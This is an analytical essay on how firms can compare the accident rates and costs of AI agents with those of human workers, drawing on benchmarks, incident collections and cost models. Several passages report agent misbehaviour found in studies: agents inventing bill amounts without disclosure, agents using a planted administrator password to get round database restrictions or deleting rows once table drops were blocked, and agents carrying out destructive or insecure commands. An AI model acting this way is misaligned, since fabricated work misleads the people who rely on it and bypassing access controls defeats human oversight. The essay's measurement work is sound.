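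It is harder to say how badly people err. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that two senior spreadsheet auditors independently gave figures suggesting that about 5% of spreadsheets contain what one of them called "show stopper" errors. But KPMG, an accounting firm, found 91% of 22 spreadsheets to be wrong, counting only errors that would make a difference to decision makers. The human accident rate therefore varies eighteenfold depending on which of these definitions of a serious error is used. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) describes a finer measure, the size of the error as a percentage of the correct bottom line. This percentage still doesn't measure cost, since a 1% error in the price of a company can lose more money than a 50% error in the budget for an office party. Before comparing agents with people, the analyst should set a monetary threshold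 for serious errors and apply it to both.

Clerks who copy data from forms make far fewer errors than people who build spreadsheets. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reviews 93 papers that checked data from medical studies. When one person typed in the data, the pooled error rate was 0.29% of fields. When two people typed the same data independently and a third settled the differences, it was 0.14%. When people had to find the right facts in a patient's medical record and copy them out, it was 6.57%. The papers date from 1978 to 2008, so these rates may not describe a modern office. Garza and colleagues warn that differences in counting can change a rate by a factor of two or more, as much as the difference between single and double entry.

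### Which person to compare with

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, giving both the same instructions, response format and tools. Accident measurement needs the same equal conditions but a different sample. A representative sample of adults suits the question of how close AI is to ordinary human ability, but firms select the people they hire for a job such as accounting, so an agent's accidents should be compared with those of workers who do the task.

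Suppose an agent at the invented firm enters 100,000 invoice fields a year. It gets 0.20% of them wrong, and each wrong field costs $50, so the gross accident cost is $10,000 a year. The net cost depends on which workers' error costs the firm subtracts from that figure.

| Who would have typed the invoices | Error rate | Human accident cost | Net accident cost of the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
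| An average clerk | 0.29% | $14,500 | −$4,500 |
| A careful and competent clerk | 0.10% | $5,000 | +$5,000 |
| The clerk the agent actually replaced, four months into the job | 0.58% | $29,000 | −$19,000 |
| A clerk who already uses AI to read invoices | 0.12% | $6,000 | +$4,000 |

The average clerk's error rate is the pooled rate for single entry. The new clerk's rate is twice that, consistent with the ratio of about 2 to 1 that Panko reports between inexperienced and experienced workers. The other two rates are invented.

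To find the net accident cost, the firm should subtract the cost of the errors the replaced clerk would have made. That clerk was new and would have gained experience over the year. *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial* reports that data-entry error rates took six to seven months to settle in a vaccine trial in the Philippines. If the clerk would have reached the average rate after three more months, the human accident cost for the coming year is about $18,100, not $29,000, and the agent's net cost is about −$8,100.

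The average worker is a reasonable baseline when nobody knows which workers will be replaced, such as when a government estimates the effect of agents on a whole occupation. A careful and competent worker is the appropriate baseline for questions of negligence and legal standards.

Where staff already use AI, the realistic alternative to an agent is a person with an AI tool. An agent can have fewer accidents than unaided staff and still add accidents if staff using the tool have fewer still. This baseline needs a date, because it will change whenever the firm updates the tool.

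One worker's record is usually too short to give a reliable error rate. If a clerk made three errors in 1,000 fields, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.9%, a range that includes every rate in the table. Pooling the records of colleagues who do the same job gives a more reliable rate, but it moves the comparison partly back towards the average worker.

### Errors before and after review

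The agent that gets 0.20% of fields wrong makes fewer errors than one clerk typing alone (0.29%) but more than two clerks with a third to settle differences (0.14%). The second comparison doesn't show that people are more accurate, because only the clerks' work was checked before its errors were counted. If an equally good check halved the agent's errors, its rate would be 0.10%.

People also check their own work as they go. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) explains that the familiar error rates of a few percent are for errors that people neither detected nor corrected. But *Teaching spreadsheet development using peer audit and self-audit methods for reducing error* (2008) lists experiments in which researchers counted errors before participants could correct them. Agents can also correct themselves, for example by testing their work before handing it over. A fair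 comparison therefore measures human and agent error rates at the same stage, such as when the worker hands over the work or when the firm releases it.

Review can greatly reduce an error rate. In an experiment by Panko, individuals who inspected a spreadsheet caught 63% of its errors, and teams of three caught 83%. If people get 3.9% of cells wrong, one reviewer would leave 1.4% wrong and a team would leave 0.7%. Suppose an agent gets 2% of cells wrong before review. That looks worse than the 1.4% in people's reviewed work, but the agent made about half as many errors as they did, and the same reviewer would reduce its rate to 0.7%.

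Reviewers may not catch the same share of an agent's errors as of a human worker's. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work* (2025), which compared agents and human workers on the same tasks, found that agents often fabricated material to make a task look finished and struggled to extract data from pictures of bills. A made-up amount in the right column is hard for a reviewer to notice. An analyst should measure the share of errors that reviewers catch separately for each kind of work.

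The net accident cost depends on the errors that reach customers. If the firm would have paid two clerks to type every invoice and now sends out the agent's work unchecked, the right comparison is between the clerks' 0.14% and the agent's 0.20%, because customers will see more errors. This doesn't show that the agent types less accurately than a clerk, because the firm has also removed a check. Restoring that check may be cheaper than going back to clerks.

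### Errors that nobody records

People notice few of their own errors. Panko describes a study in which drivers hit the wrong pedal about once an hour, though its director had worried that the mistake would be too rare to measure.

People often fix the mistakes they notice without telling anyone. Hospitals have studied this more than offices have. *Implementation of an audit with feedback knowledge translation intervention* cites estimates that staff report 25% to 70% of medication errors. It also cites a survey in which 34.8% of nurses and physicians had reported less than a fifth of the errors they had noticed in the past year. Some thought harmless errors weren't worth reporting. An office clerk who fixes a wrong invoice before it goes out probably has even less reason to report it. Drivers also leave minor crashes unreported.

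Firms usually log an agent's commands and messages, so its errors are easier to find than those of human workers. Suppose the staff make 100 errors and record 40 of them, while an agent doing the same work makes 60 and the firm finds 57 of them using the log. The agent would appear to err about 40% more often than the staff when it actually errs 40% less often.

Under-recording distorts the number of accidents more than their total cost, as long as people report the expensive ones. For example, 90 small accidents at $20 each and 10 large ones at $2,000 each cost $21,800. If staff report all the large accidents but only a third of the small ones, the records show 40 accidents costing $20,600. The count is 60% too low, but the cost is only about 6% too low. An analyst who combines the accident rate from an audit with the average loss from the records would overestimate the cost, because the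 average recorded loss is $515 and the true average is $218.

This reassurance doesn't cover expensive errors that nobody traces. A wrong formula can make a firm underprice its work for years without anyone recording the error. Agents' logs don't solve this problem, because someone still has to read them and judge what was a mistake. In the Replit case, the false message about the rollback would look like any other line in a log. If nobody reads the logs, the bias against agents shrinks and could even reverse.

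A blind audit would correct most of this. The firm draws a random sample of finished jobs from agents and staff, matched for difficulty, and removes names, times and anything else that shows who did the work. The same inspectors then check every job against one written definition of an error. They should check whole jobs, because people's accuracy can change partway through. *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* found that mistakes were more common in the last fields of a form than in the first, so checking only the top of each page would understate the clerks' errors.

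Inspectors miss errors too, so two of them should examine each job separately. Suppose one finds 30 errors and the other finds 24, with 18 on both lists. The second inspector found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%, so her 24 are probably about 60% of the total, which puts the total at about 40. Together they found 36, leaving about four that neither saw. This estimate will tend to be low because some errors are hard for anyone to find. In one study Panko cites, three of the 14 errors had detection rates below 10%, even though the inspectors were experienced spreadsheet developers. None of the audits of working spreadsheets that he reviews used separate inspectors in this way.

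An audit that checks only finished documents will miss errors such as a correct spreadsheet emailed to the wrong person, so the sample should also include sent messages and deleted files.

### Signs of a bad baseline

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers who use a human baseline should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and any important differences between the human and AI tests. A firm can ask for the same details about a baseline for office work, including one from a company selling agents.

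A national average may be a misleading baseline for a specialised task. Someone who used the 0.29% rate for typing as the baseline for an agent that extracts facts from medical records would understate human error more than twentyfold, and might reject a very good agent. Even within one project, the average can be far from the error rate at every site. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* gives error rates for four sites, ranging from about 0.015% to 2.12% of entries. The combined rate works out at 0.84%, more than thirty times the rate at either of the two best sites and well below the rate at either of the other two.

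An error rate has to be reported with the level of review the work had received. In the same project, the reported error rate was 0% at all four sites after supervisors had corrected every discrepancy between the two sets of entries. Someone who saw only that figure might think the clerks never made mistakes. The figure also can't include cases in which both clerks entered the same wrong value, perhaps because they misread the same handwriting.

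Data from easier cases are harder to spot. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* covers four trials of a drug for intestinal worms. Clerks made the fewest data-entry errors in Brazil, where few patients had some of the infections, so they had fewer nonzero numbers to type.

Agents can create the same problem when they take over the easy part of a job. Suppose the firm's clerks get 0.1% of fields wrong on clean invoices and 1% wrong on messy ones. The firm then gives the clean invoices to an agent, which gets 0.2% of fields wrong, and leaves the messy ones to the clerks. The next report shows the clerks making five times as many errors per field as the agent, even though the agent makes twice as many errors on clean invoices as the clerks did.

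## Measure how often and how badly agents err at the same task

Agents are easier to test than people because a researcher can put one through hundreds of tasks in a simulated office for a few hundred dollars. WorkBench, one such test, simulates an office with a calendar of 300 events, an inbox of 500 emails, records on 200 customers, a project board and website statistics. The agent gets one of 690 requests, 26 software tools and up to 20 steps to complete it. A program then compares the final state of the office with the correct one, so the agent can use any method and correct its own mistakes along the way.

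*WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models on these tasks. It records a side effect when the agent takes a wrong action, such as emailing the wrong person. On the original 2024 version, the best model, GPT-4, had side effects on 26% of tasks. On the 2026 version, the best model, Claude Fable 5, had them on 1.9%, and Mistral Small 4 had the highest rate, at 44.3%.

| Model | Completed | Side effects | Failed without side effects | Cost per task |
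| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 1.9% | 0.4% | $0.355 |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 95.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% | $0.076 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 88.0% | 6.8% | 5.2% | $0.022 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.0% | 18.1% | 21.9% | $0.036 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 58.8% | 30.3% | 10.9% | $0.027 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 38.3% | 44.3% | 17.4% | $0.006 |

A firm's choice of model therefore partly determines its agent's error rate. Switching from Kimi-K2.6 to Gemini-3.1-pro costs about $1.40 per side effect avoided. Switching from Gemini-3.1-pro to Claude Fable 5 costs about $28 per side effect avoided, and the difference between those two models is only about seven tasks out of 690, which could be due to chance.

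The drop from 26% to 1.9% somewhat overstates the progress, because Styles and Miller also changed the test. They corrected faulty questions and answers, which alone raised GPT-4's completion rate from 49% to 57%, and gave agents a more reliable way to call tools. On the revised test, GPT-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4, had side effects on 22.3% of tasks, so the improvement is still nearly twelvefold. Some of that improvement may come from models having memorized the answers, because the tasks and their answers have been on the public web since 2024 and newer models may have trained on them.

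In Styles and Miller's figures, harmful failures have become much rarer but make up a larger share of all failures. Claude Fable 5 failed about 16 tasks, and about 13 of those failures had side effects. For GPT-4 in 2024, fewer than half of failures did. These figures contradict Styles and Miller's statement that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways.

The 1.9% is an error rate, so it can't be used as *p_A*, the probability that a task ends in an accident. In one failure that Styles and Miller describe, the user wants a meeting with Dmitri if he has overdue tasks. Two of his tasks are due that day, so they aren't overdue yet, but the agent books the meeting anyway, which wastes half an hour. Sending one customer's details to another could cost thousands, but WorkBench counts the two errors equally. Styles and Miller expect agents to do worse in a real office, because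 a real inbox holds years of messages and plenty of spam. However, colleagues in a real office might notice an agent's errors.

WorkBench didn't test people, so we can't subtract a human rate from the 1.9%. If people make errors on 1% to 5% of simple mental actions, the range Panko gives, a person would have a 3% to 14% chance of making at least one error on a task with three such actions. This is a rough guess, and not every error would have a side effect, but it suggests that the human rate wouldn't be zero.

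A test of 690 tasks is also too small to measure rare accidents. Even the 1.9% rate has a range of roughly 1.1% to 3.2% from chance alone, and the true range is wider because the tasks come in groups of ten similar ones. Suppose the invented firm wanted to confirm that its agent has an accident on one job in 1,000 and its staff on one in 500. It would need about 23,500 jobs from each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. At 10,000 jobs a year, that would take more than two years, during which the firm would probably change the model. Most firms will therefore have to measure common errors and estimate what share of them turn into accidents.

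### Tests that set traps

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, for what it calls blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. The agents showed this tendency in 80.8% of cases on average.

That figure is the share of cases in which the agents set out to do the undesirable action. They completed it in 41.3% of cases, which is the closer equivalent of WorkBench's side effects. The gap between attempts and completions was widest for small models. Llama-3.2-11B set out to do the wrong thing in 88.8% of cases but completed it in only 17.7%, because it wasn't capable enough.

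The test has 90 tasks on a simulated desktop computer, each with a trap. In one, the user asks the agent to run the script that tidies a folder. The folder holds two scripts, and agents often run one based on its name, without reading it, and delete all the files. In another, the user asks the agent to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them. Shayegani and colleagues wrote the tasks by hand and refined them in trial runs so that they would "reliably elicit" the behaviour.

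Because they chose the tasks for making agents fail, the failure rate says little about ordinary work. Let *q* be the share of ordinary tasks that contain such a trap, *r_T* the error rate on those tasks and *r_O* the error rate on the rest. The overall error rate is

$$r = q \times r_T + (1 - q) \times r_O .$$

Suppose an agent errs on 40% of traps and 2% of everything else. Its overall error rate is 2.04% if one task in 1,000 is a trap, but nearly double that, 3.9%, if one in 20 is. Nobody has measured *q*, the share of tasks that are traps, for any real office. The 40% would also be too high if everyday traps are easier to spot than the ones kept after the trial runs.

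The test is also unfair as a comparison with people, because its designers kept the tasks on which agents made mistakes. Agents would probably do much better than people on 90 tasks chosen because tired clerks get them wrong at the end of a shift, such as working through long columns of nearly identical account numbers.

These tests help compare safeguards. When Shayegani and colleagues added an instruction to consider safety, feasibility and context, Claude Opus 4 carried out the undesirable action in 12.2% of cases, down from 38.9%. Even with the instruction, one agent noted that open access to the files was insecure and recommended a safer setting, then typed the command for open access anyway.

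### How much of the loss the workplace decides

An agent's error rate also doesn't measure what happens after the error. Besides testing scripted mistakes, Kaya and colleagues ran 9,468 trials in which live agents worked on nine kinds of database. They set their hypotheses and thresholds in advance. Most trials used four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The requests were everyday tasks such as freeing disk space or clearing out a test area, but most had a hazard nearby that the agent wasn't told about, so these rates don't describe ordinary work either.

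Every fiftieth record in the live data was marked as under legal hold. Kaya and colleagues counted a permanent loss if an agent had deleted or wrongly altered any of these records and the database's own recovery features could not restore them. The table gives the results for the four main models. In the first three columns, the agents had the access that each database's quick-start guide provides. In the last column, they had the restricted access that vendors recommend for applications, except on Kafka, where the researchers wrote the restrictions themselves.

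| Database | Loss before recovery | Permanent loss | Permanent loss of original records | The same, with restricted access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cassandra | 14.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 15.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 6.9% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 10.9% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 11.3% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 13.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
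| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 13.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 15.3% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | 15.5% | about 6% | not applicable |

Agents destroyed protected records about as often on Cassandra as on PostgreSQL. The difference in permanent loss comes from a default setting. Cassandra takes a snapshot before anyone empties or deletes a table, and these snapshots undid every loss. (Kaya and colleagues added this recovery test after seeing their first results, and ran it within seconds of the mistake. On ClickHouse, where a deleted table stays recoverable for eight minutes by default, a firm that noticed later would lose more.)

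In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss, the agent lost only records in a backup copy, and the originals survived. Most of these cases came from one request, in which the user told the agent to remove everything except five listed tables. The backup was not on the list, so the agents did what the user had asked by removing it. A careful employee might have questioned the request, but no human workers were tested on it.

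On Valkey, the database layout turned a small mistake into a large loss. The researchers had put the live data in the database where every connection starts. In 23 trials, an agent trying to empty the test area wiped the live data because it didn't switch databases first. The same mistake would have failed on the SQL systems, where sessions didn't open inside the live data. GitLab's engineer made much the same mistake when he ran a deletion on the wrong server.

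Restricting access helped only where it blocked the command that caused the damage. It eliminated the loss of original records on Valkey and Kafka, but changed almost nothing on PostgreSQL and MySQL, because the recommended restrictions still let an application delete individual rows. In the disk-space task, when the database blocked an agent from emptying or dropping a table, some agents deleted rows from it instead, in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. The researchers had also planted an administrator's password in the data. Agents with restricted access saw it in 106 trials and used it in 24 of them, mostly to make a change that the database had just blocked.

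The live agents worked without backups, so only the scripted mistakes provide evidence that the vendors' minimum backups undo every loss. Those backups were minutes old and nobody had done any work since they were made, so a real firm would probably lose some recent data.

Permanent loss also varied by model. With default settings, it ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% across the four models, about as wide a range as across the nine databases. All four models were small and ran on one laptop, and a more capable model might make fewer mistakes or do more damage with each. Kaya and colleagues build a database tool, which gives them some incentive to show that database settings matter, though they have published their records for others to check.

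If a firm measures its staff on Cassandra and its agent on MySQL, the agent will appear to lose data and the staff won't, even if both make the same mistakes. To learn which is more error-prone, the firm has to give both the same permissions and backups. If that removes most of the difference, the firm can probably reduce data loss more cheaply by changing a setting than by changing who does the work.

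### Agents and people on the same work

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work* compared 48 freelance workers with four agent systems on the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Programs checked the results at several points in each task. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the workers'.

One agent put invented amounts for scanned bills in a spreadsheet without disclosing that it had made them up. Another could not extract figures from the company reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web for replacements. The study gives no rate for such fabrication, which can be worse than failing to produce a spreadsheet because it may lead the firm to pay the wrong bills rather than just cause a delay. Logs may not reveal the fabrication. The summaries researchers generated of the agents' work often just repeated the user's request, such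 as extracting data from five receipts, even though the agent had made up five entries.

On the tasks that both agents and freelancers completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged $24.79 a task on average, while the two agents whose costs the study estimated came to $0.94 and $2.39. That leaves more than $22 a task that a firm could spend on checking the agents' work. But freelancers who handed whole tasks to AI worked 17.7% more slowly than those who used none, partly because they had to verify and debug the output. Those who got help with single steps worked 24.3% faster. About a quarter of the freelancers' workflows involved AI tools, so the study's human baseline already mixes people working with and without AI.

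The study used agents from 2025 and only three people per task, so a firm can't infer much about its own agent today from the exact gap in quality. The study also measures failures to do the job, many of which cause no accident.

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on realistic professional tasks, has some data on severity. Experts compared GPT-5's work with a human professional's, and other experts then rated a sample of the comparisons GPT-5 had lost. They rated about 29% of its work in these cases as bad or catastrophic. This includes the roughly 3% rated catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". In 23% of cases, the second expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's.

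The 3% is a share of the model's losses, so a model that loses half its comparisons would produce catastrophic work on 1.5% of its tasks. An analyst would need the same figure for people to calculate a net count, but the experts rated only the model's losses. Some of the professionals' work may also have been dangerously wrong, perhaps in the comparisons that GPT-5 won.

The closest thing to a comparison by severity comes from medicine. The systems tested there only give advice, so they aren't agents, but an agent could act on the same kinds of errors. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) built 100 cases and 1,000 variants from real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, with details altered to protect the patients. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for the harm of taking a wrong one or leaving out a right one.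 An error counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated that action agreed it was.

Advice from the 24 AI systems in the main analysis could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Most of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a vital test. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

WorkBench, by contrast, would not count many omissions as side effects, so an agent that did nothing would have none. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini completed about the same share of WorkBench tasks, but GPT-5.1 looks much safer, partly because it more often failed without causing side effects. If the task was to warn a customer about a deadline, failing to do it might cost more than emailing the wrong colleague. A comparison between agents and people should count the losses from work left undone for both.

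Wu and colleagues also recruited 101 generalist physicians for a randomised trial. Each wrote treatment plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they chose. The physicians' plans scored higher when they had access to AI, but still below those of the leading models working alone. The score combines how many of the proposed actions were right with how many of the right actions the plan included, and one severe error counts as much as 24 mild ones. Wu and colleagues don't report how often the physicians' plans risked severe harm, so the models' rates of 2.9% to 24.6% still can't be compared with a human rate.

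The trial probably makes the physicians look worse than they are in general. Its cases came from questions that a generalist had chosen to send to a specialist, so they are problems that generalists find hard, just as the tasks that Shayegani and colleagues chose are ones that agents find hard. The scoring program was also strict about actions that a plan implied without stating, which penalises anyone who writes short notes, although Wu and colleagues applied the same rule to the models.

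The physicians and GPT-5.4 worked on the same cases, unlike the invented firm's agent and staff, and made partly different errors. If the physicians had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either alone. Replacing a generalist with an AI system would therefore remove some omissions and introduce others, and some patients would be worse off even if the average improved.

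### Whether existing safeguards catch agents' mistakes

Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025) that AI mistakes stand out more for their weirdness than for their frequency or severity. People tend to err at the edge of what they know, so someone who makes one calculus mistake will usually make others. They also err more when tired, and they often know when they are unsure. Organisations have built safeguards around these patterns, such as rotating casino dealers and marking the limb that needs surgery. A language model, in contrast, may fail at seemingly random points and sound just as confident when it is wrong.

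Their claim is mostly about one factor in the accident rate, *s*, the share of errors that survive checking. This share may be higher for an agent if reviewers look in the wrong places. The invented amounts in the spreadsheet fit this well. A person who can't read a bill usually says so, and a reviewer who relies on that will accept a neat column of invented numbers. The agent's error of recommending the safer setting and then typing the dangerous one is also hard to match with any common human habit.

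Other failures resemble mistakes that office workers make. In WorkBench, agents stopped searching after five results, although the tool's instructions said that a search returns at most five, and one agent compared a percentage with a raw number. Many of the errors that have largely disappeared since 2024 were stranger. Older agents, for example, sent mail to a placeholder address copied from a tool's documentation, which Styles and Miller saw only once in the 2026 runs they examined. These few published examples suggest that the strange errors agents made in 2025 aren't permanent, but they can't show that AI errors in general are becoming more like human ones.

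There is also evidence that AI errors are not random. Kaya and colleagues ran each trial three times with different random seeds. For each model, in 94% to 96% of task versions, all three runs agreed on whether data was permanently lost. The model with the most losses lost data in 12% of its trials. If those losses had been random, its three runs would have agreed only about 68% of the time. An agent's failures can therefore be predictable to someone who has seen it attempt the task, even if they would have been surprising beforehand. This consistency also means that many copies of an agent can repeat the same error, which affects the total cost. Yet Wu and colleagues found that every model did worse when they changed case details that should not have affected the advice, which supports Schneier and Sanders.

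Schneier and Sanders themselves point out several similarities between models and people. Rephrasing a question can change a model's answer, and pollsters know it changes people's answers too. Some of the tricks that get models to break their rules, such as pretending to be someone else, also work on employees. Other tricks, such as spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of letters, would fool no human.

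Safeguards seem to carry over to agents better when they don't depend on judging the worker. A database snapshot can restore a table no matter who deleted it or why. Asking workers how sure they are, or supervising them less after a good first month, relies on signs that may mean little in an agent. Some new safeguards would be impractical with people. For example, Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question many times in different words and combining the answers. Wu and colleagues found that having one AI model review another's advice worked better than having a model review its own, by an average of 2.6 percentage points, probably because different models make partly different errors. The order of the models mattered, though, and a weak final reviewer could make good advice worse.

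### Why incident tallies give no rate

Collections of real incidents avoid artificial laboratory tasks. Halamish and Tokarev (2026) compiled one for the data security company Cyera in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. They verified 344 incidents as relevant to businesses, out of 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026. In 188 of these incidents, an AI system caused harm with no attacker involved.

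Those 188 incidents can't be turned into an error rate because the collection, like the Agent Incident Registry, has no count of the tasks agents performed. With a million tasks, the rate would be about one reported incident in 5,000 tasks; with ten billion, it would be about one in 53 million. Halamish and Tokarev also say that the collection favours public and dramatic cases. There is no matching list of incidents caused by people, and firms have little reason to announce that an employee deleted a folder. Halamish and Tokarev write that a person automatically weighs a goal against limits such as whether an action is reversible, but they offer no data on people.

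The same gap makes the trend hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a jump starting that December, which they attribute to firms letting agents act with less supervision. They may well be right, but the number of agents was growing too. If firms gave agents ten times as much work and reported incidents rose fivefold, the rate per task would have halved. Journalists may also have started looking for such stories after the first few became famous.

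Even the count is uncertain, because the three categories that Halamish and Tokarev describe add up to 218 incidents, 30 more than the 188 incidents that involved no attacker. They report 65 cases of deletion and 19 of financial harm in their text, but 69 and 10 in their chart. They sorted the reports with an AI model and then reviewed them by hand, but they don't explain these differences in the published account.

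Incident counts can also mix tests with accidents. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents includes an entry titled *AI Agents Cause Digital Harm Through Blind Goal Pursuit*, which is about the laboratory study by Shayegani and colleagues. An AI-generated explanation in the entry presents the study as evidence of harm that has already happened, although every deleted file was on a simulated computer. Halamish and Tokarev used OECD trackers among their sources but checked cases by hand, so they may have removed entries like this one. Anyone who counts such a monitor's entries without checking them will count some experiments as accidents.

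Surveys that count the firms with at least one incident don't measure how often agents err per task. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Survey Reveals 82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports that 65% of the organisations that responded had an incident related to AI agents in the past year. If the chance of an incident is *p* per task and a firm runs *n* tasks, the chance that it has at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That comes to about 63% for a firm with 100 tasks and an incident rate of one in 100, and also for a firm with 100,000 tasks and a rate of one in 100,000. The survey result could therefore reflect either a high incident rate or a large number of tasks.

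A tally of accidents can still help a firm fix faults. Halamish and Tokarev report that in almost all the deletion cases, a coding agent could run destructive commands without anyone having to confirm them. A firm can require confirmation without knowing the accident rate.

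## Turn error rates into a total cost

Once a firm knows how often people and agents have accidents at a task, and what those accidents cost, it can add up the yearly cost for each. The total for agents has to include accidents on any extra tasks they do beyond what people would have done, because firms tend to use more of anything that becomes cheap.

Let *N₀* be the number of tasks people would have done in a year without agents, and *N₁* the number that agents now do. Let *h* now stand for the human accident cost per task, *p_H* × *L_H*, and *a* for the agent's, *p_A* × *L_A*. If agents take over all the human tasks and add some of their own, then

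$$\text{net accident cost} = N_0(a - h) + (N_1 - N_0)\,a + \Delta K,$$

where Δ*K* is the change in what the firm spends on checking. The first term is the replacement effect, the change in accident cost on tasks that people would otherwise have done. The second is the expansion effect, the accident cost of extra tasks that the firm does only because agents made them cheap.

Suppose a company's staff would have handled 100,000 customer requests a year, and its agents handle 300,000. An accident costs $500 whoever causes it. People cause accidents on 2% of requests and agents on 1%, so the accident cost per request is $10 for people (*h*) and $5 for agents (*a*). Spending on checking stays the same.

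| | Calculation | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gross accident cost | 300,000 × $5 | $1.5 million |
| Replacement effect | 100,000 × ($5 − $10) | −$0.5 million |
| Expansion effect | 200,000 × $5 | +$1.0 million |
| Net accident cost | −$0.5 million + $1.0 million | +$0.5 million |

The agents have half the human accident cost per request, yet accidents cost $1.5 million a year instead of $1.0 million. If checking is unchanged, the net cost is positive when *N₁*/*N₀* exceeds *h*/*a*, which is 2 here. An agent with a tenth of the human accident cost per request could do ten times the work before the net cost became positive.

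### Whether the extra tasks belong in the sum

The replacement effect alone shows whether agents do the existing work more safely than people. The expansion effect comes from doing more work, so it is no sign that agents are careless. A company that hires 200 more people will also have more accidents, even if the new staff are as careful as the old. But to judge whether automation has increased total harm, the company has to count the extra accidents too.

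If a company counts the accidents on extra requests when deciding whether to use agents, it must also count what those requests are worth. Otherwise any increase in requests looks harmful. If each of the 200,000 extra requests is worth $12 after the agent's fee, they bring in $2.4 million and cause $1.0 million of accidents. If each is worth only $3, they bring in $0.6 million, which is less than the accidents cost, and the company would do better to drop them and keep the agents on the original 100,000.

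The value of an extra task is hard to observe, but prices set rough limits. In the comparison of freelancers and agents, people charged about $25 a task and agents cost between $1 and $2.40. A company that wouldn't pay a person $25 and accept $10 of accidents presumably values the task at less than $35. It must also value the task at more than the agent's fee, so the range is wide.

Some extra tasks prevent accidents elsewhere. GitLab's staff didn't know that their regular backups were failing, and an agent that tried to restore a backup every night would probably have found out. The losses such a task prevents count among its benefits.

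### What one accident costs

The loss *L* is the sum of direct loss, recovery costs and harm to outsiders. If an agent emails one customer's details to another, the company may lose nothing directly, spend $150 of staff time on apologies and paperwork, and expose the customer to harm worth $350. *L* is then $500, whether or not the company compensates the customer.

A company's own books will usually show too little. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, separate first-party losses, such as damage to the policyholder's own data or reputation, from liability to outsiders who sue. A customer who is harmed and never finds out appears under neither heading. Insurance claims leave out more. In the contracts that Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, describe, the part of a loss *S* that a policy covers is

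$$\min\big(\max(S - D,\; 0),\; C\big),$$

where *D* is the deductible and *C* the limit. With a deductible of $50,000 and a limit of $1 million, a $20,000 accident produces no claim, and a $3 million accident produces a claim of $1 million.

The loss depends on the kind of work as well as on backups and permissions. Xu and colleagues note that the same model can be harmless in a test environment, costly in a software migration and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow. They multiply the other factors in an action's risk score by its irreversibility, so an action that only reads data scores zero however uncertain the agent was. A company should therefore estimate *L* separately for each kind of task.

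### Rare large losses

A few very expensive accidents can outweigh the savings from a low accident rate. If one agent task in a million ends in an $8 million loss, perhaps because the agent deletes the main customer database and its backups, the agent's average accident cost rises by $8 per task, from $5 to $13. The average for human workers is $10 per task. The agent still has about half as many accidents as they do, but its accidents now cost 30% more per task.

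The company might not find out for years. At 300,000 tasks a year, it has a 74% chance of avoiding the large loss in the first year and a 41% chance of avoiding it for three years. It would record an average loss of $500 in a year without the large loss and about $3,200 in a year with one, compared with a true average of $1,300.

A short record without a large loss is weak evidence about losses this rare. If *p* is the chance of a large loss per task, the chance of *n* clean tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 300,000 clean tasks, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000. At $8 million per loss, that rate would cost $80 a task. To show that large losses add no more than $5 a task, which is the agent's whole advantage over people, the company would need 4.8 million clean tasks, or sixteen years at the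 current pace.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND applied this reasoning to driverless cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites their finding that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing can't establish how reliable life-critical software is.

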